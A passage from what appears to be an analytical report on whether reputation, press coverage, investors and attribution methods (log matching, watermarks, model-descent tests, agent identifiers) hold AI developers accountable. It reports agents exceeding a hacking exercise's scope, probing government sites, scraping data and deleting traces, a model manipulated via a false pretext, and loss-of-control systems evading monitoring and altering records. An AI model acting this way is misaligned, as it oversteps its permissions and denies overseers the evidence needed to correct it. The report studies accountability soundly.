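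Little research seems to have tested directly whether the press covers the worst AI incidents most heavily. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, expect the media to favour surprising or controversial incidents, and they warn that incident data usually reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents happen. They add that the number of articles attached to an entry in the AI Incident Database is not a true measure of the attention the incident received, so researchers can't compare coverage with severity simply by counting those articles.

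### Punishing a company on uncertain evidence

Outsiders who can't see how careful a developer is have to judge it by signs such as public incidents. These signs are noisy because they also depend on luck, so careless developers often avoid public incidents and careful ones can still have them.

Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a public scandal each year and a careless one has a 15% chance (these numbers are invented). If a scandal costs a developer $1 billion in future profit, being careful saves an average of $100 million a year, so the threat to its reputation makes care worthwhile if care costs less than that. But each year, 5% of careful developers would still lose $1 billion through no fault of their own, and 85% of careless ones would lose nothing. If scandals were a less reliable sign of carelessness, so that a careful developer had a 10% chance of one, the incentive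 to be careful would halve to $50 million. Outsiders could restore it by doubling the penalty for each scandal, but that would also double the penalty for careful developers who were unlucky.

For reputation to deter harm, customers have to leave a developer after a bad sign, even when they suspect it was bad luck. This can be unfair to the developer, but customers can't fix that by forgiving the developers they trust, because a developer that could expect forgiveness after any scandal would lose its reason to take care.

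Customers may not leave a developer after a scandal if most developers are careful. If half of all developers are careful, a scandal raises the chance that a developer is careless from 50% to 75%, and its customers have good reason to leave. If 95% are careful, a scandal raises that chance from 5% to only about 14%, and many customers may sensibly stay. So as an industry becomes more careful, the threat of losing customers does less to keep it careful.

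A clean record provides almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. For example, a careless developer might have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one no chance. If a customer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only 50.25%.

### When only one kind of care is visible

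Noise weakens the incentive to take care, but it doesn't turn a company away from any particular kind of care. Uneven visibility can. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study an employer whose worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. When the employer can measure only task 1, the best rate of pay for measured results is

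β = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the hidden task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

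If the two tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for measured results. If the hidden task is valuable enough, the employer should pay nothing for measured results, because any bonus would draw effort away from the hidden task, where it is worth more. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more.

For an AI developer, the measured task might be preventing offensive outputs, which users share online within hours, and the hidden task might be finding and guarding against dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer has $100 million to spend on safety and that returns diminish, so four times the money does twice as much good. Spending $x million on offensive outputs protects $30√x million of the company's profit, while spending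 $y million on dangerous capabilities protects only $10√y million, because few outsiders would notice the difference. The benefit to society is $10√x million from the first and $50√y million from the second.

| | Spent on offensive outputs | Spent on dangerous capabilities | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's best split | $90m | $10m | $253m |
| Its best split if offensive outputs cost it twice as much reputation | $97.3m | $2.7m | $181m |
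| Its best split if both kinds of care then matter equally to its reputation | $50m | $50m | $424m |
| The best split for society | $3.8m | $96.2m | $510m |

When offensive outputs become twice as damaging to its reputation, the company cuts its spending on addressing dangerous capabilities by almost three quarters, which leaves society more than a quarter worse off. An employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model could correct this by lowering the bonus, but nobody controls how strongly the public reacts to offensive outputs.

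This result depends on the budget being fixed. If the company could spend as much as it found profitable on each kind of care, it would spend $25 million on dangerous capabilities in both of the first two cases, and greater outrage over offensive outputs would not reduce that amount. Developers can raise more money, but they can't quickly find more specialist researchers or add weeks before a launch that rivals are racing to beat. But some work serves both purposes. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may reduce both abusive text and advice on weapons, in which case public anger about the abusive text would also lead to some protection against the weapons.

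Companies' reports to investors show a similar imbalance. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents and matched 1,901 of them to SEC filings the companies involved made before and after. The companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Alphabet's filings, for instance, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, which also appears within single companies.

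Filings show what a company thinks its investors should know, which may differ from where it spends its safety budget. They also cover only listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. But the trend fits the multitask result. Between 2016–19 and 2024–26, the share of system failures whose risk type the filings never mentioned fell from 61% to 19%. For harms to society, that share was 99% before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

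### Who brings hidden conduct to light

Companies rarely report their own failures to investors, so someone else usually has to discover them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings.

Journalists can reach a large audience, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that coverage influences opinion most when a technology is new and people have little experience of it. But journalists mostly depend on others for facts from inside a company. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history.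 OpenAI spoke about the episode only after Reuters reported it, and CTech noted that the company did not immediately explain why it had waited. The researchers could do this work because the agents had left traces on a public site, and they would have found nothing if the agents had behaved the same way on OpenAI's own network.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. Press attention may have encouraged this, since OpenAI had promised the framework when it acknowledged the wiki episode.

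Employees can see skipped tests, ignored warnings and models that nobody outside the company has used, while journalists can't. But one employee may know only part of the story, and outsiders can't easily check an account that rests on confidential documents. Speaking out can also end the employee's career, so legal protection is important. The people who know most about a risk may have helped to create it, or may hold shares that would fall in value if they spoke.

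Outside evaluators can test a model directly, and they sometimes find what its developer has missed. OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told it in August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise. Two of the 19 events the institute identified involved an OpenAI model. Publishing such findings can change companies' behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which AI companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public.

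However, evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see anything internal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation uncovered far more than the public could have learned alone, but a less cooperative company could have refused to allow it.

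Victims can report harms without anyone's permission if they know they are victims. A hacked company can inspect its own systems, but someone refused a loan by a biased model usually can't inspect the model, and a child who depends too much on a chatbot may see nothing wrong. All the incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* came through third parties such as journalists, litigants or regulators, and none included a child's own account.

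### When accurate reporting would restrain developers

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory to examine when journalists and other commentators would keep developers careful. In such models, people copy what has worked well for others in their position. A commentator can either pay to investigate a developer or guess whether its product is safe. Commentators who investigate always report correctly, while those who guess may be wrong. Users either follow the commentator's recommendation or never adopt the product.

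If commentators investigate, users avoid unsafe products and careless developers earn nothing. Safety then pays whenever the profit from sales exceeds its cost. The harder part is getting commentators to investigate, which they do only if

s × e × (b + w) > k

- s is the share of users who follow recommendations.
- e is the chance that a guess is wrong.
- b is what a commentator's reputation gains from a correct recommendation.
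- w is what it loses from a wrong one.
- k is the cost of investigating.

If every user listens to commentators and guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is better for commentators than guessing only when their gain from being right plus their loss from being wrong exceeds twice the cost of investigating. When it does, and safety is also profitable, developers in the model end up being careful even though regulators do nothing. When the gain and loss are both small, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the users, developers, commentators and regulators, and the models playing commentators likewise investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough.

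This supports the idea that the press can partly replace regulation, but some of the assumptions are optimistic. One is that a guess is equally likely to be wrong however many developers are careful. If nearly all were careful, a commentator could call every product safe without investigating and almost always be right, so investigation would decline once it had succeeded. Commentators also gain or lose standing only if their audience eventually learns who was right. That happens quickly with a faulty chatbot, but a correct warning about a rare catastrophe may remain unconfirmed for decades. Balabanova and colleagues identify the cost of investigating as the main limit and recommend more openness from developers and regulators to reduce it. For a model that exists only on a company's own servers, investigating may cost more than any newspaper can afford.

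### How visible the four catastrophes are

The first evidence that someone could use an AI model to make a pathogen comes from tests of what the model can do. If a model is available only through its developer, outsiders depend heavily on the results that the developer publishes or lets evaluators obtain. Anyone with the right expertise can test an open-weight model, so the risk is easier to see in advance. People would notice an outbreak, though perhaps not AI's part in it.

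Outsiders can see more of the risk of a large cyberattack by AI agents. Evaluators regularly test models for hacking ability, and the victims of smaller break-ins have the skills to investigate them. However, outsiders can't easily judge how well a developer contains its own agents. An attack that closed hospitals would be obvious, but one that only stole data or lay dormant in a power company's network could go unnoticed for a long time.

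Loss of control over an AI system might well begin inside the company developing it, where the newest models run first. Almost all the early evidence would then be in that company's records. If the system avoided monitoring, the developer would not see the danger either, so even an honest company could not warn anyone. By the time the harm was obvious to everyone, a boycott could do little to prevent it.

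The risk of slow social damage is familiar, but people find it much harder to see whether the damage is happening. For harms this diffuse, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A survey might show that people's judgement or skills had declined over twenty years, but researchers would need the companies' records to work out how much any one product had contributed.

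## Tracing a harm to the company that built the system

Outsiders who have seen a harm can't punish a company for it until they connect the two. When the harm involves AI, they need to know which system acted, who directed it and who is to blame, and the answers can point to different parties. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent on a frontier developer's model, and a criminal tricks the agent into stealing data from a bank. The developer built the system that the criminal directed, and the blame might fall on the criminal, on the shop for giving the agent too much access, or on the developer for training a model that was easy to trick. If the criminal had instead stolen a copy of the model and run it at home, the shop would have had no part, and people would ask about the developer's security.

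### Whether markets care who is to blame

Airline crashes are a good test of whether blame matters to investors, because everyone knows at once whose plane it was. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) compared share prices after 34 fatal crashes caused by pilot error and 22 for which the airline was not at fault, all between 1964 and 1987. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of airline safety research, reports that after the pilot-error crashes airlines lost about 1.6% of their value in one day and 2.3% in two, or $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. The estimated losses after the other crashes were about half as large, and so imprecise that Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors don't penalise an airline that was not at fault.

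Rose is more cautious because a statistical test could not rule out that the two groups of airlines had lost the same amount. Official investigations usually take months, so investors were partly guessing at the cause in the first two days, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. Mitchell and Maloney also estimated that a third to a half of the loss after pilot error came from higher insurance premiums rather than damage to reputation.

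An aircraft manufacturer is to an airline roughly what an AI developer is to a business that uses its model. On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Rose reports that McDonnell Douglas, which built the plane, lost about 10% of its market value within four days, and another 10% when the US aviation regulator grounded every DC-10. American's shares fell by about 2% at first, which could have been chance, and by 5.3% on news of the grounding. Later evidence suggested that poor maintenance was the likely cause, and McDonnell Douglas recovered at least part of its initial loss.

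So investors at first blamed the builder more than the operator, and changed their minds when they learned more. The grounding makes this reading less certain, because it cost the manufacturer and the airlines money regardless of who was to blame. But if AI follows the same pattern, a developer could quickly lose market value over a fault that turns out to be its customer's, and recover some of it later.

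### Matching a victim's logs with a developer's records

When an agent runs on its developer's machines, both the developer and the victim can have a record of what it did. The victim's servers log the time of each request, the network address it came from and what it asked for. The developer can log the account behind each session, the instructions the model received, its written reasoning and every command it issued.

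To match the two records, the victim picks a few distinctive details, such as an unusual file name and the time of the request to the second. The developer then searches for a session that sent the same request at that time. The time alone is rarely enough, because a large provider's agents may send thousands of requests every second, but a rare string of characters combined with the time can identify the session. From the session, the developer can see which model acted and which account directed it, though the account may be under a false name or stolen.

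This method works only if both parties kept their logs and the developer is willing to search its own. A developer that promises customers not to store their conversations has less to search. The method also works less well when the agent's commands run on the customer's own computer, because the victim's logs then show the customer's address, and the victim can't tell from them which of several developers to ask.

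In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign that it had traced through its own records. It said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for a security firm doing defensive tests.

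Anthropic could be sure which system had acted because the sessions were on its own servers. Its conclusion about who directed the campaign was harder for others to check, and some security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators they could compare with their own data. In the public account, most of the blame fell on the hackers, though a critic could also ask why the model had been so easy to fool. A developer that discovers a hostile state misusing its product can gain some credit by announcing it. It has much less reason to search the same records, or to publish what it finds, when they might show that its own carelessness caused a harm.

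### Tracing OpenAI's agents from outside

In the autumn of 2026, several groups traced web traffic to OpenAI's agents without access to the company's records. They could do this because many of the requests had passed through public services that keep a visible history. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used data from a website-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive for *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report published by the research organisation Transluce. They found that AI agents had probed US government sites aggressively and made two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against a Canadian agency. They found no case in which the agents obtained non-public information.

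Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, attributed similar activity to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm began investigating only days before publishing. It found that between March and 20 September the agents had taken mostly public data from 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group.

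Another researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, studied more than 16,000 queries that agents had sent to a United Nations statistics site between 13 April and 19 June. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026) reported that he thought it "highly likely" that OpenAI had operated the agents. Some requests carried labels such as CHATGPTTEST1, and there was a link to a public wiki that others had already connected with OpenAI's agents. Anyone can type such a label, so one alone is weak evidence, but an impostor would have had to keep up the pretence for two months and use the same wiki. OpenAI did not confirm the attribution at first. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* (2026) reported that an initial review by the company later found some overlap with misbehaviour it had already investigated. OpenAI said it expected its investigation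 to last months.

The outsiders therefore established fairly well which company's systems had acted, but they learned much less about why. Howard-Jones could not fully establish what tasks the agents had been given. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* (2026) reports that the agents had also used temporary accounts and had deleted some records or made them inaccessible, and that Asymmetric could not tell whether this was deliberate concealment or a result of the limits of a test exercise. OpenAI described most of the activity as routine research tasks.

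The answer matters for blame because an agent that hides its tracks on purpose suggests a failure of training, whereas one that was only working around the limits of a badly designed test suggests poor engineering. OpenAI holds the best evidence. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες* (2026), a Greek account of the Financial Times's reporting, relays a warning from one of Asymmetric's founders that OpenAI's delay in telling the victims could make a full investigation harder. She said that OpenAI has the main access to the agents' recorded reasoning, while the victims hold only some records of what the agents downloaded.

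### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's output. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from many plausible options. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The division changes at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose from the favoured part. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can repeat the division and count how many words came from the favoured part.

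If a share γ of the vocabulary is favoured at each step, then a text of n words with g favoured ones has the score

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. If half the vocabulary is favoured, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. A text with 140 scores about 5.7, and fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. A 20-word text with the same proportion, 14 favoured words, proves very little, because about 6% of unmarked texts of that length contain at least as many.

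So the method needs long texts that the model could have worded in many ways. It works poorly on a line of code or a list of chemical names, where there may be only one right word. Later changes to a text can also remove the watermark. A perfect match identifies the developer whose model wrote the words, but not the customer who used it, unless the developer used a different key for each customer. Many harms also leave no text behind. Investigators of an outbreak would have the pathogen but probably not the conversation in which someone learned to make it.

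### Open-weight models and tests of descent

The developer of an open-weight model has no records of its use, because users need no account and their prompts and the model's answers never reach the developer. A list of downloads doesn't help much, since it may be very long and people can pass copies on. Users also control the software that chooses each word, so they can decide whether it adds a watermark.

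Investigators may still be able to identify the model. People often adapt an open-weight model by training it further, and the adapted copy usually keeps many traces of the original. If investigators have seized the copy, they can compare its parameters with those of published models. The copy's parameters usually remain close to the original's, whereas separately trained models have unrelated parameters.

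If investigators can only send questions to the suspect system, they have to compare answers. They send the same prompts to the suspect, the possible original and a range of unrelated models, and check whether the suspect agrees with the original unusually often. If the suspect agreed with the original on 70% of 1,000 prompts, and the unrelated models agreed with the original on between 45% and 55%, that would be strong evidence that the suspect was derived from the original. The same 70% would be weak evidence if some unrelated models reached 68%.

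The comparison can mislead when two companies trained on similar data, or when one trained its model on the other's answers without copying any parameters. Extensive further training may weaken the resemblance. Investigators also have nothing to test if a criminal ran the copy once and then deleted it. If the original was never released, only its developer can make the comparison or allow someone else to.

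A successful test identifies the original developer, but not the person who ran the copy. If the model was stolen, the test would embarrass the developer before anyone found the thief. That gives the developer a reason to protect its models, and perhaps also a reason not to help with the test. If the developer published the model, people disagree about blame even when the facts are clear. Some would hold the developer responsible for releasing something dangerous that it could not recall. Others would treat the model like a kitchen knife and blame only whoever misused it.

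### Agents that can change their names

An agent can also carry an identifier, like a car's number plate. The developer or an independent registry records who operates the agent and gives the agent a secret cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with this key, and a website checks the signature using the matching public key. After a harm, the victim finds the identifier in its own logs and asks the issuer for the operator's name. This works even if nobody kept the agent's conversations, and regardless of whose computer the agent ran on.

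However, an agent can omit its identifier, so the method restrains only agents that need to use websites that turn away unidentified visitors. The method also depends on how well the issuer knows its customers. The ERC-8004 standard, proposed in August 2025 for agents that do business over the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting identifier and a public record of customers' feedback. It records which blockchain address controls the agent, but not which person or company controls the address.

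Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study what this does to reputation. In their model, an agent's business grows with its rating and with the length of its record. In each period its operator can serve customers honestly, or take some of the money they have entrusted to the agent and carry on with a damaged reputation or a new identity. Compared with honest work, cheating brings an immediate extra gain of

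(θ − f − s) × v − k + o + c

- v is the money the agent handles in the period.
- θ is the share of it that the operator can take.
- f is the agent's fee, as a share of the money.
- s is the share that the agent has to deposit as a stake, which it forfeits if it cheats.
- k is the cost of starting again.
- o is what it costs an honest operator to have the stake tied up.
- c is the cost of doing the work well.

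For example, suppose an agent with no stake handles $100,000 a month for a 5% fee and spends $1,000 on doing the work well, leaving a profit of $4,000. If its operator could take half the money and start again under a new identity for $1,000, cheating would bring in $45,000 more than honest work that month. If the new identity earned nothing for three months and then regained all the old business, the operator would forgo only $12,000, so cheating would pay. Ignoring interest, the new identity would have to earn nothing for more than eleven months before honesty paid. But if customers knew who the operator was and never came back, the operator would lose $4,000 a month forever. At an interest rate of 1% a month, that loss is worth $400,000, so the operator would stay honest.

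A good reputation also makes cheating more tempting because it brings in more money to take. In the example, doubling the business doubles the immediate gain from cheating. A stake can offset this temptation. If the agent had to deposit $45,000 for every $100,000 it handled, the immediate gain would fall from $45,000 to whatever it costs an honest operator to tie up that much money. That cost makes honest work less profitable, so a large stake can also drive away honest operators or change how much effort they make.

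A frontier developer can't easily abandon its name, since its staff, data centres and contracts stay where they are. The many smaller operators who run agents on a developer's model can do so more easily. If one of them disappears after a harm, the developer may be the only company left to blame, which would give it some reason to check who its customers are. If the operator used an open-weight model, there may be nobody able to check.

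### How certain an accusation has to be

Most tracing methods give a probability. Suppose that ten developers are equally likely to have built the system behind an attack, and that investigators have a test which flags the true source 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If they test one developer and the test flags it, the probability that it is the true source is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.09 / 0.108 ≈ 83%

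About one accusation in six would therefore be wrong, because nine of the ten developers are innocent and the test has a small chance of flagging each of them.

If all ten developers are tested and the test flags only one, the probability that the flagged developer is the source rises to 98%. This assumes that the true source is among the ten. If, before testing, there is an even chance that the attack came from somewhere else, such as a developer nobody had thought of, the probability is only about 80%.

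Whether 83% is enough depends on who has to act. A customer who can easily switch to an equally good rival may leave on much weaker evidence, and doesn't have to justify the decision to anyone. A newspaper that printed such accusations as fact would be wrong in about one story in six, and might face a libel suit each time. It would more likely report that researchers suspect the developer, as TechRadar did with the phrase "highly likely".

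In many countries, civil courts decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and 83% is well above that threshold. But a claimant usually also has to show that the company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, and judges are often reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone. A one-in-six chance of error is far too high for a criminal conviction.

The chance of tracing, a, in the inequality from the first section therefore depends partly on the standard of proof. If customers act on an 83% probability, a single test of the true source leads to punishment 90% of the time. If they wait for a newspaper that requires 95%, a single test is never enough. A second test with the same error rates, if its errors were independent of the first's, would raise the probability to 99.6% when both flag the same developer. But both tests flag the true source only 81% of the time,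 so requiring both lets more guilty developers escape. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because similarities between two models that cause an error in one test may also cause one in the other.

### When better tracing weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that better tracing does not always improve deterrence. Its model, designed with cyberwarfare between states in mind, has several possible attackers, one of whom may get an opportunity to attack a defender. The defender then sees some imperfect evidence and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains from punishing the right attacker and loses from punishing the wrong one. It can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

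An attacker compares what it would gain from an attack with the extra punishment it should expect. It attacks if the gain, as a fraction of the cost of being punished, exceeds

x* = Σ [π(s) − π₀(s)] × r(s)

Here π(s) is the chance of seeing evidence s if this attacker attacks, π₀(s) is the chance of seeing it if nobody attacks, and r(s) is the chance that the defender punishes this attacker after seeing it. The sum covers every kind of evidence the defender might see. Evidence helps deter an attack only to the extent that the attack makes it more likely, and only if the defender acts on it.

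The defender has to divide its suspicion among the possible attackers, so each one's behaviour affects the rest. If one of them attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after any ambiguous attack and suspects the others less, so the others attack more often too. AI developers might behave similarly, although a careless developer only accepts a higher risk of harm and doesn't set out to cause it. If one developer is notorious for badly contained agents, victims with ambiguous evidence will suspect it first, and its rivals will have a little less reason to be careful.

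Baliga and colleagues identify four improvements that always strengthen deterrence, or at least never weaken it:

- detecting more attacks whose authors the defender can identify correctly
- reducing false alarms
- detecting more attacks of every kind, as long as this doesn't affect how well the defender identifies the attacker
- failing to notice an attack at all, where the defender would previously have noticed it but not been confident enough to punish its author.

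An attack that the defender detects but can't attribute to the right party makes the evidence against other attackers less reliable, so the defender is better off not detecting it.

Deterrence can weaken when a defender detects more attacks but becomes worse at identifying who made them. In one of the paper's examples, a defender faces attackers A and B and punishes only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of A's attacks, but evidence pointing to B is always right. A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and B at 50%. The defender then learns to detect the attacks it used to miss, but they look like B's. Evidence against B falls below 75% certainty, so the defender stops punishing B, and B attacks at every opportunity. Some of B's attacks have always looked like A's, so now that B attacks more often, evidence against A also falls below 75%. The defender stops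 punishing A too, and A also attacks at every opportunity.

Stronger proof can also lead to more attacks by making weaker evidence less convincing. In another example, a defender faces one attacker and sees evidence after three quarters of attacks, but also after a quarter of the periods without one. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender punishes two thirds of the time when it sees the evidence. The defender then discovers a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. It always punishes when it finds the code. But when it sees only the old evidence, the missing code makes an attack seem less likely, so it punishes only a third of the time. The attacker responds by attacking a third of the time instead of a quarter.

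If most large AI developers watermarked their models' output, a journalist with an unmarked text might doubt that it came from any of them, and so give less weight to other evidence that one of them was responsible. That doubt might be justified, but it would benefit a careless developer whose watermark often failed.

These examples show that better tracing can backfire, not that it usually does. They assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. If attackers didn't change their behaviour, better evidence could only help, because the defender would punish the right party more often.

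In the model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those who are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe that they were responsible. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean network addresses. By the same reasoning, the developer whose agents leave the most recognisable traces would be the best one to impersonate. Now that the public knows what the labels on OpenAI's traffic looked like, similar labels will be weaker evidence.

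If the defender can commit in advance to how it will respond, every attacker attacks less, or at least no more. The best commitment is to punish more readily after some kinds of evidence. After very ambiguous evidence it may be better to punish less, because when there are fewer attacks, a larger share of alarms will be false. The defender should also concentrate on the attackers who would respond most to a stronger threat, who may not be the most aggressive. A crowd of customers can't make such a commitment, but a government or a large company could write into its contract what evidence would lead it to cancel, and would then be less tempted to let a doubtful case go.

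Having a milder punishment available can also weaken deterrence. A defender who is unsure of its evidence may choose the mild punishment when it would otherwise have chosen the severe one, and attackers expect this. For instance, a large customer that can demand an apology and a review may do that instead of cancelling its contract.

### Tracing the four catastrophes

If someone used an AI model to help make a pathogen, investigators would have to trace the model through that person. Laboratory analysis might show where the pathogen came from, but not what its maker had asked a chatbot. Investigators who had a suspect could search the suspect's devices and ask developers for the account records. Without a suspect, they would have to search everyone's conversations. If a million people had asked a model about biology and the search wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 1,000 innocent people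 would become suspects. An open-weight model would leave no account records, though investigators might find a copy on a seized computer.

A large cyberattack leaves far more evidence. If the agents ran on their developer's machines, the victims' logs and the developer's records could identify the model and the account, as long as the developer cooperated. The 90% chance of tracing assumed in the first section seems reasonable for such an attack, but it is too high if the attacker used a stolen or open-weight model. If outsiders could trace only half of all large cyberattacks to a developer, the incentive would fall from about $800 million to about $450 million. States would also have good reason to make an attack look like someone else's.

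In a loss-of-control case, blame may be easy to assign because no user gave the harmful instruction. If the system was still on its developer's servers, few people would doubt whose it was. Evidence would be harder to get, because the system might have altered or deleted the records. The agents that put some of their web activity out of investigators' reach suggest that this could happen even without a clear intention to deceive. If the system had copied itself elsewhere, investigators would need to test whether it came from a particular developer's model, and they would need that developer's help if the model was unreleased.

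Slow social damage has no attacker and no single system to identify. Companies' records could show who used which products and for how long, but even with complete records, people would disagree about how much of the damage AI caused. Any blame would probably fall on the whole industry, so a developer that was more careful than its rivals would get little credit.

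## Delay, rarity and losses too large for a company to feel

Outsiders might see a harm and trace it to the right company, but only fifteen years after the decision that led to it. A loss that distant or that unlikely may have little influence on the decision. The threat of losing business also stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's value.

### What a future loss weighs today

If a company can earn 5% a year on its money, a loss of $1 billion ten years away should count for $614 million in today's decisions, because $614 million invested now would grow to $1 billion by then. That is still a strong deterrent. But the people making the decisions may give the loss much less weight, because they may have left the company before it comes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes John Downer, who has written a book on catastrophic technologies, on why companies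 find it hard to hold anyone to account for preventing very rare accidents. Managers, he says, hold their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter.

A manager who stops caring about the company's losses after leaving gives a loss T years away the weight

((1 − m)(1 − f) / (1 + r))^T

Here m is the chance each year that the manager leaves, f is the chance each year that the company fails, and r is the interest rate. The table uses invented values for all three to show how much a future loss of $1 billion counts today.

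| Years until the loss | Interest of 5% only | Also a 20% yearly chance that the manager leaves | Also a 10% yearly chance that the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $952m | $762m | $686m |
| 5 | $784m | $257m | $152m |
| 10 | $614m | $66m | $23m |
| 20 | $377m | $4m | $0.5m |

Over ten years, interest removes about two fifths of the weight, and the manager's likely departure removes almost nine tenths of what remains. A company can reduce the effect of departure by paying managers in shares they must keep for years after they leave.

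Owners who hope to sell before the trouble starts also have a short horizon, but this makes them less careful mainly when the buyer can't see the risk. A buyer who knows about the risk will pay less for the company, so the seller bears the expected loss.

Investors can bring a distant loss forward in the same way, but only if they know about the risk. Suppose a company with steady profits is worth $1 trillion to investors who want a 5% return, and they learn that it has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would destroy it. To expect the same return, they now need annual profits equal to 6% of the company's price, so its value falls by a sixth, or about $167 billion, on the day they learn of the risk. Even a 0.1% risk would lower its value by about $20 billion. Ceccarelli and Wang's study of ChatGPT's release suggests that investors sometimes react to AI risks before any loss.

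### Companies whose bills come late

Some industrial diseases appear decades after a worker's exposure. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, analysed how companies respond to such hazards. The damages are large, so a company gains a lot by avoiding liability, and the long delay gives it many ways to do so. For example, it can leave the dangerous work to a separate small company, which will have little money when the injured workers sue. A change in liability rules in the early 1970s made this more attractive, and Ringleb and Wiggins link it to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. Small firms enter an industry for many other reasons, so this is only suggestive evidence that companies were avoiding future claims.

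Delay can help a large company too. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988), a study of asbestos litigation, found that powerful companies such as Johns-Manville could postpone liability and sometimes escape it, partly because the diseases took so long to appear. But a company that large also had the potential to compensate its victims, which a small firm often lacks.

Oil and gas wells in Texas provide a better test. An operator has to seal a well at the end of its life, when it no longer brings in money, and a small operator could take the income and go bankrupt before paying for the sealing. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to buy a bond, in effect insurance against environmental costs that the operator could not pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to measure how much the chance of escaping these costs through bankruptcy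 had mattered. Each operator had to comply from its first licence renewal after the requirement took effect in March 2002. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose their timing.

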